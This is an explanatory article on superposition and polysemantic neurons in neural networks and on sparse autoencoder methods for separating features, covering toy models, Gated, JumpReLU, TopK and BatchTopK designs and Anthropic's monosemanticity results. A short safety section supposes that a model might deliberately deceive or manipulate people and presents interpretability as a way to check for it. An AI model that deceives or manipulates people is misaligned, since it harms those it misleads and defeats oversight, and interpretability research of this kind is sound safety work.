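# Separating superposed features in neural networks: methods, tests of success and value for AI safety

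## Why one neuron can respond to several features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by finding the parts of it that do the computing. The obvious parts to examine are its neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curved edge or a dog's head, and their role is easy to describe. Many others respond to several things that seem unrelated. Superposition is a proposed explanation for this. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it stores them along overlapping directions, and a single neuron may then respond to several concepts. Methods for separating superposed features are meant to recover the individual concepts. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and some now doubt that the concepts overlap much.

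### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. A layer of $m$ neurons produces $m$ activations, which form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis for each neuron.

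Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately through a wide hidden layer, whose units are called the transformer's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

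### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes with. This description is vague, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which much of the later work builds on. The first counts any function of the input, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding model might have learned about chemistry that no human knows. The third, which they adopted provisionally, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

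What makes the subject tractable is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Write $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on some input (zero if the feature is absent) and $W_i$ for its direction. The activation vector is then a weighted sum:

$$h = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + \dots + f_n W_n$$

Only this last step is linear, and the route from pixels to "there is a dog here" can be as complicated as it needs to be. The best-known example of features stored as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". We would also expect features to be stored as directions because a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer, so it can pick out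 such a feature in a single step. A feature stored in a more complicated form would take extra layers to pick out.

The formula combines two ideas, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is a single direction, and the second is that features add together and a stronger feature means a longer vector. Olah thinks the second is the important one. Days of the week might occupy a whole surface rather than separate directions, with "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Most interpretability work could adapt to that with little change, but it would have to start again if features did not add and scale.

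The individual axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. In an MLP layer, however, the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This gives the neuron axes a special status, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, and makes training somewhat more likely to align features with them. If training always gave each feature its own neuron, interpretability would consist of examining neurons one at a time.

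### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons do respond to a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (2020) reports that they found families of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges at one orientation. They could work out from the weights how these neurons detect curves, and when they set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

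They also described neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these images share a visual quality that a person would overlook, they looked at images that a computer had optimised to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. Those images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. A neuron of this kind is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility of polysemantic neurons back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing in brains "mixed selectivity". Language models have such neurons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model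 responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

Polysemantic neurons make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that also responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one by one.

One case in InceptionV1 suggested that the mixing had a purpose. In a middle layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, looking for wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. In the next layer there was no such neuron. The car feature had spread over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. So the network had already separated cars from everything else, and then mixed them back in. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and guessed at the benefit: if cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can still tell which one is present, and the network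 has saved some neurons. (In 2026 one of the co-authors, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread this evidence.)

Some neurons in language models may only appear to mix concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that excite a "multi-concept" neuron may share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and banks that lend money may just be responding to the word "bank".

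### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network in advance, so nobody can check directly whether they overlap. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a network small enough that they could choose its features.

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$. The same matrix, transposed, then tries to read the features back out, with the help of an adjustable offset $b$ and a ReLU:

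$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat f$ match the original. The loss is the squared error summed over inputs and features, with a weight $I_i$ for how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_{f} \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Multiplying out the readout for that feature, before the ReLU, gives

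$$\|W_i\|^2 f_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, f_j \;+\; b_i$$

The middle term is interference. It is zero when the directions are at right angles, but a space of $m$ dimensions can contain only $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. Any additional direction must overlap with at least one of them.

Without the ReLU, the model gives each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and discards the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a larger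 model with twenty features and five dimensions, overlap began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones as sparsity rose.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of this fits on one line of arithmetic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it out in full. Take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number:

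$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

To read $f_1$, apply a ReLU to $h$. To read $f_2$, apply a ReLU to $-h$. With $p = 0.01$ there are four possible inputs:

| Active features | Probability | $h$ | Readout of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

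The readout is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and the input looks empty. This happens once in ten thousand inputs and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the average total error is $2p^2 = 0.0002$. Giving the one dimension to $f_1$ and always reporting $f_2$ as absent would produce an error whenever $f_2$ is active. The average error would then be $p = 0.01$, fifty times as much. Sharing the dimension gives a lower average error whenever $p$ is below one half.

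Another way to score the readout is by the share of a feature's variance it explains. Each feature has variance $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, and the ReLU readout leaves an error of 0.0001 per feature, so it explains about 99%. The best linear readout for $f_1$ is $0.01 + 0.5h$, which gives 0.51 when $f_1$ alone is active and −0.49 when $f_2$ alone is active. It explains exactly 50% of the variance, however rare the features become, because it cannot map negative values of $h$ to zero as the ReLU does.

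This has a practical side. A common way to ask whether a network represents something is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier on its activations. Shi and colleagues draw the warning that a poor probe score need not mean the feature is absent, since a nonlinear readout might recover it almost perfectly. The 50% ceiling itself belongs to an extreme case, though, with two directions exactly opposite. A wide layer can do better. A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ directions at right angles, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$, and interference between any two of those is slight. (How many features a real layer could use in this way is a harder question, with its own set of bounds.)

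A better decoder cannot always recover superposed features. For example, suppose three features are represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, which is the same result as an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

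### Why sparsity matters

The argument from the two-feature case applies generally. Storing an extra feature helps whenever that feature is active, so the benefit is proportional to $p$, the probability that a feature is active. The harm comes mostly from inputs on which two overlapping features are both active, and the probability of that is proportional to $p^2$. When features are rare enough, the benefit is therefore greater than the harm.

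Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the full model by sorting its loss according to how many features are active at once. At high sparsity, inputs with one active feature dominate the part of the loss that matters. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero, and a slightly negative offset $b$ removes small positive interference too. A linear model can't remove interference in either way, so overlap between features never lowers its loss.

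Depending on its importance and sparsity, a feature in the toy model gets its own dimension, shares one or is not represented, and the best solution switches abruptly between these outcomes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the model settled on half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsities, which matches the opposite-pairs arrangement. It also arranged some features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and it is probably the part of the paper to rely on least.

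Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved that the basic advantage of overlapping directions also holds in a nearly identical model that uses a power function instead of the ReLU. With a cubic function, many features and very sparse inputs, the best overlapping arrangement reduces error by an amount that grows as the cube of the number of dimensions. With directions at right angles, or in a linear model with any directions, the reduction grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

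Kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values, may be a more accurate term than sparsity for what lets features share dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) examines how a network divides a fixed number of dimensions among features. Shi and colleagues explain that in the paper's quadratic toy model, features of middling importance can receive a fraction of a dimension if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is on 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, far above this threshold, but the threshold may not apply to other models.

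### From stored features to mixed neurons

The hidden layer described so far has no activation function, and hence no neurons in the strict sense. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there as well, features lined up with neurons. With dense features, every neuron was monosemantic. As features became sparser, some neurons began to respond to a second feature and then more. For a range of sparsities, the same small network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does.

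Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with shared neurons. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way. When the features were sparse enough, training found approximate solutions that handled more features than there were neurons. Many of the neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would seem to represent a single feature, and the mixture would show up only among the weaker ones. Researchers had reported this pattern in language models.

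The resemblance is only suggestive. The experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" show that superposition can arise from ordinary training when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. They do not show that language models meet these conditions, and the paper says it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes one neuron carry $0.71(f_1 - f_2)$ and the other carry $0.71(f_1 + f_2)$. Both neurons would now be labelled polysemantic, because each responds to both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation recovers both exactly. *Mechanistic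 Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, also notes that features can fail to line up with neurons even when there are exactly as many neurons as features.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can still recover every feature to some stated accuracy. The rotated pair is not in superposition because its directions do not overlap.

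Because training starts from random weights, a neuron can come to respond to several features by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own and the activation function favours aligning features with individual neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, and training strengthens existing matches. If something also pushes each feature towards a single neuron, such as noise or a penalty on the total size of the activations, both features can end up on the same one.

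Such collisions are likely even when a network has many more neurons than features. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, any given pair of features has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out on the same neuron, but there are 32,640 pairs, so we should expect about eight collisions. Roughly half of them disappear during training, because the two features push the neuron in the same direction and only one remains. In the other half, the features have opposite signs on the neuron, and the arrangement can last. The two features then share a direction, as in the code $h = f_1 - f_2$, but by chance rather than because the network lacks space. This requires that the two features seldom appear together, since otherwise the resulting errors would cause training to separate them. It is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way.

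The remedy depends on why a neuron responds to several features. If the layer has too few neurons, adding more would relieve the shortage, but if features share a neuron by chance, doubling the layer's width would only halve the number of collisions. Researchers cannot tell which cause applies from a list of the things that excite the neuron.

### Why safety researchers want the features apart

Testing a model shows how it behaves on the inputs that somebody thought to try. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for saying that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and a way to catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Both require a complete list of the model's features. The aim would be to show that features for deception play no part in particular circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. The model would still have such features,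 as any model that knows much about the world will. In a network with one feature per neuron, the list of neurons is the list of features, but under superposition researchers have to construct the list. They could train networks without superposition, which would probably perform much worse, or train networks with less of it so that the rest is easier to decode. They could also take an ordinary network and work out its feature directions afterwards, which leaves the model intact but requires finding an unknown number of directions from the activations alone.

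## The view that features can be recovered with a sparse dictionary

Researchers at Anthropic first tried to eliminate superposition by training language models with very few active neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that neurons were still polysemantic even when the researchers allowed only one to be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible.

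Training a model to predict text can favour neurons that respond to several features. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is lower, so training favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict text will generally have polysemantic neurons however sparse their activations are, and they turned to decoding ordinary networks after training.

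### Why sparsity should make recovery possible

The view behind this work combines the linear representation hypothesis with sparsity. An activation vector $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of directions, few of which are active on any one input:

$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_M d_M$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and each $z_i$ is zero or positive. The set of directions is the dictionary.

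With 512 neurons and 4,096 directions, recovering the $z_i$ means solving 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. These equations have infinitely many solutions, but usually only one in which almost all the unknowns are zero. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when this sparse solution can be found. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of recovering the features. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in how many are active. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a number that is linear, up to a logarithmic factor. For 50 active features, the linear map would need about 2,500 dimensions, while the sparse search would need a modest multiple of 50.

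Compressed sensing usually assumes that the directions are known, but those in a trained network have to be found. Sparse coding learns the directions and the strengths together from many examples. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trace learned dictionaries to work by Olshausen and Field in 1996, which was particularly influential in image processing.

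The case for using a sparse dictionary assumes that features add linearly and that few are active at once. Some proponents think the method could be useful even if these assumptions are partly wrong. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that a sparse, accurate and understandable description of the activations would be useful in itself, even if some of the network's computation used a different format.

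### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. The SAE's hidden units are called latents, though many papers call them "features", which assumes that they match features of the larger network.

The first step is to collect activations from one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and saved the neuron activations at 250 token positions in each. This gave 10 billion vectors, which they shuffled so that every training batch drew on many passages.

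The encoder then turns each vector $h$ into $M$ latent activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a pattern to look for, $b_d$ is roughly the centre of the data, and $b_e$ sets how strong a match has to be before the latent switches on. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active latents:

$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

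Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the total activation of the latents, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser. We would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, L0, but that number changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The directions must keep length 1, since otherwise training could halve every latent and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

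Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a little over 8 billion vectors, in a million steps. They judged that more data made the latents easier to interpret. They also found that the autoencoder worked better when the encoder and decoder had different weights. When latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions tilted away from each other, which helped to distinguish the features.

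The last step is to label the directions learned in training. Researchers run the SAE over a large body of text and collect passages where a latent is active. A person or a language model then proposes a description of what the latent represents. To test the description, a language model can use it alone to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. It is best to include weak activations as well as the strongest, since a mixture of meanings may show up only among the weak ones.

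A more powerful algorithm could find the $z_i$ by searching over combinations of directions for each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but chose the weaker SAE because it scales to billions of examples and resembles an MLP layer. The resemblance matters because a stronger method might extract information that the network itself cannot access, and the resulting "features" would play no part in the network's computation.

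### A pass with three directions in a plane

The earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, also shows what this simple encoder can and can't do. Let the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have length 1, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions, also uses them in its encoder, and has offsets of zero.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then $h = d_1$ and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact, as before.

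If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then $h = d_1 + d_2$. The dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, because each active feature subtracts $\tfrac12$ from the dot products of the other two. The latents are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and the decoder returns $\tfrac12(d_1 + d_2)$, so the SAE identifies the right features but reconstructs them at half strength.

Different encoder weights would not solve this. Latent 1 should equal 1 when feature 1 is active alone, with feature 2, or with feature 3. That requires zero weights and an offset of 1, but then latent 1 would also equal 1 when feature 2 is active alone. A search over combinations would be more accurate, since $(1, 1, 0)$ is the sparsest set of positive strengths that rebuilds the vector exactly, but it would be slower than the SAE's encoder.

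The loss is usually smaller in a large layer, where most pairs of directions can be nearly at right angles. If the dot product were $-0.05$ instead of $-0.5$, two active features would each be recovered at 95% of their strength. But errors add up as more features become active together, so the method needs sparsity.

### What "Towards Monosemanticity" found

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their one-layer model and studied one with 4,096 most closely. In that dictionary, 168 latents never activated in 100 million tokens. Another 292 activated less than once in a million tokens and behaved oddly in other ways, so the researchers left both groups out of their analysis.

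One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% where the latent is strongly active and falls to 25% where its activation is weakest. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

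The latent also affects the output in the way its label suggests. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at a high value made the model produce text that fitted the label. This is stronger evidence than the match with Arabic text, because the SAE was trained on activations alone, without information about their effect on the output. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first latent.

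Bricken and colleagues chose that latent because it was easy to test. To assess typical latents, they had a rater score randomly chosen latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater worked from examples covering the whole range of activation strengths and first tried to form a hypothesis about each unit. The score, out of 14, combined the rater's confidence in the hypothesis, its specificity, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

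The only rater was also an author, and the sample covered 162 latents and neurons. But the gap is very large, and latents also did better in a separate test. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged from a unit's description which tokens the unit would promote, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while guessing would give 50%.

In the most instructive test, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which erased what the network had learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to one particular token, such as "file", and most of the others made little sense. Human ratings were higher for the trained network. But when Claude predicted activations from descriptions of the latents, the median score was higher for the shuffled network, since a latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe.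 A good score for predicting activations therefore does not show that a latent reflects anything the network learned. The latents' effects on the output are much stronger evidence, because on that test the shuffled network scored no better than chance.

Bricken and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the reconstruction. With 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP layer provides, and with 131,072 latents it kept 94.5%. They warn against treating these percentages as the share of the layer that anyone understands, because some latents are hard to interpret and the remaining loss may come from a long tail of rare features.

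Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the company, repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. However, more than half of his latents were hardly ever active, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

The number of latents also affects what they represent. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and see it as a change of resolution, with a small dictionary summarising what a large one lists in detail. (Splitting and absorption, where a specific latent silences a more general one, also raise doubts about whether latents are the network's own units, and Matryoshka training tries to reduce both.)

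### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose that one feature is active with strength 1, its latent already has the right direction, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The loss is

$$(1 - z)^2 + 0.2z$$

The slope of the loss is $-2(1 - z) + 0.2$, which is zero at $z = 0.9$. The loss there is 0.19, compared with 0.2 at the correct value, $z = 1$. The trained SAE therefore underestimates the feature by 0.1, even though it could represent it exactly, an error called shrinkage. For a feature of strength $s$, the loss is lowest at $z = s - 0.1$, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength, and any feature below 0.1 disappears.

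Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues traced the trouble to the encoder's two jobs. It has to decide which latents are active, and there the penalty is useful. It also has to estimate how active they are, and there the penalty only does harm. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{magnitude}_i) & \text{if } \text{gate}_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

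The penalty applies only to the gate. The gate's on/off output provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty acts on the positive part of the gate's value before the switch. Another loss term penalizes errors when the decoder reconstructs the activations from those same values, which trains the gate to detect features that matter for reconstruction. The two parts of the encoder use the same directions, with different scales and offsets, so the design adds few parameters.

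On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as the older design for a similar quality of reconstruction. The older design had 50% more latents in this comparison, to offset the extra compute needed to train Gated SAEs. Blinded raters found the two designs' latents about equally interpretable, with a slight but inconclusive advantage for Gated SAEs.

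Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues then tested whether shrinkage was the whole problem. They took an ordinary SAE, kept its directions and retrained only the scale and offset of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. Gao and colleagues similarly kept the active latents of an ordinary SAE and recalculated the best strengths. The strengths went up, as expected after shrinkage, but the reconstruction was still worse than with their own design. The L1 penalty also seems to lead training to worse directions, which can't be repaired by correcting the strengths afterwards.

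Penalizing the number of active latents avoids the problem. In the example above, a fixed penalty of 0.2 for any value above zero makes the loss 0.2 at $z = 1$ and 1 at $z = 0$. Any value in between gives a loss above 0.2, so the loss is lowest at exactly $z = 1$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found a way to train with such a penalty. They replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged.

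For example, suppose a latent has a reading of 1 when its feature is present, and interference causes readings of up to 0.3 when the feature is absent. A ReLU can remove the false readings only by subtracting 0.3 from every reading, which lowers the true reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true reading at 1.

The difficulty is that moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a given input, so the slope of the loss is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the slope is not zero. Write $\pi_i$ for the reading of latent $i$ before the threshold and $p_i$ for the probability density of such readings. Then the slope is

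$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (h - \hat h) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Raising the threshold slightly switches off the readings that lie right at it. The first term is the reconstruction error this adds, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it removes. Training moves the threshold until the two balance, estimating the slope from readings in a narrow window around the current threshold.

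JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, more accurately than Gated SAEs at every sparsity level tested.

### Dead latents and a fixed number of active ones

Some latents stop activating during training. Once a latent is inactive on every input, it no longer affects the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents in a large SAE could die without countermeasures.

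Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling. At four points during training, they took each latent that had not activated for 12,500 steps and reset it to point towards an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This helped but also caused sudden jumps in the loss.

Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They started training with each latent's encoder pattern parallel to its decoder direction. They also added an auxiliary loss, in which the dead latents try to rebuild whatever the live ones have missed. If $e = h - \hat h$ is the remaining error, the SAE takes the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate $\hat e$. The full loss is

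$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat e\|^2$$

The second term gives dead latents a gradient and adds only about 10% to the training compute. With both measures, 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

Gao and colleagues used a loss with no sparsity penalty. Their activation function, TopK, keeps the $k$ highest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because the loss doesn't penalize the latents' strengths, it doesn't shrink them. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly, whereas with an L1 or L0 penalty they have to try several values of $\lambda$ and see how many latents each one leaves active.

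TopK gives every token the same number of latents, even though some tokens have more to represent than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ highest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ becomes the average number of latents per token. The resulting SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. They used very few on the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. After training there may be no batch to compare with, so the SAE instead keeps values above a fixed threshold, estimated from the lowest values kept in a number of batches.

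BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK in both models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. On the small model GPT-2, it also did better than JumpReLU throughout. On Gemma 2 2B, it rebuilt activations more accurately than JumpReLU. Replacing the model's original activations with BatchTopK's versions harmed its predictions less than using JumpReLU's at the sparsest of three settings, but not at the other two.

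These designs are closely related. A Gated SAE with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE after training, with a single threshold for all latents. TopK in effect chooses a new threshold for every token. The designs differ mainly in how training sets the threshold, so it is unsurprising that their results are close and depend on the model. BatchTopK is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which learns a separate timescale for each latent, uses it in every SAE it trains.

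### Training on the network's output

All these designs aim to reconstruct the activations, but a direction that contributes a lot to the activations may have little influence on what the network does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the SAE to preserve the network's output. They replaced the original activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The loss was the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the network's original predictions and the new ones, plus the usual L1 penalty.

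The SAE could preserve the network's output while changing how the later layers compute it. As evidence of this, the later layers' activations differed from the originals, and two training runs with different random starts gave quite different dictionaries. Braun and colleagues added a loss term that keeps these activations close to the originals, and the dictionaries were then similar from run to run.

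The table compares three SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small that disturb the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What training tries to preserve | Latents active per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output roughly halved the number of active latents needed, with no loss of interpretability on automated scores, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

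An example from a later layer explains part of the difference. Braun and colleagues mapped the latents so that those with similar directions were close together, and found a region with 593 latents from the standard SAE and only 2 from the one trained on the output and later layers. The 593 had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations vary most. Activations have extreme values along that direction at the first position in a text. At later positions, the exact value has little effect on the predictions. Replacing it with the value from an unrelated text changed them less than doing the same for any of the next 29 directions tested. The standard SAE still had to represent it accurately, because any inaccuracy adds to the reconstruction error.

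This cluster made up less than 2% of the roughly 33,000 live latents in the standard dictionary, so it explains only part of the gap. But it shows that an SAE can describe the activations correctly and still use hundreds of latents for something the network barely uses. All three SAEs in the comparison used the older ReLU design, so the results don't show how much training on the output would help TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

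### From one layer to large models

After the one-layer results, Anthropic wrote that the main obstacle to interpreting large models now seemed to be engineering rather than science. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 latents for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. Many features would also be so rare that the SAE might need a large part of the model's original training data to find them. Training the SAE could cost more than training the model.

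Within a year, researchers had trained SAEs with millions of latents. In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Gao and colleagues note that only about 12 million of those latents were alive.

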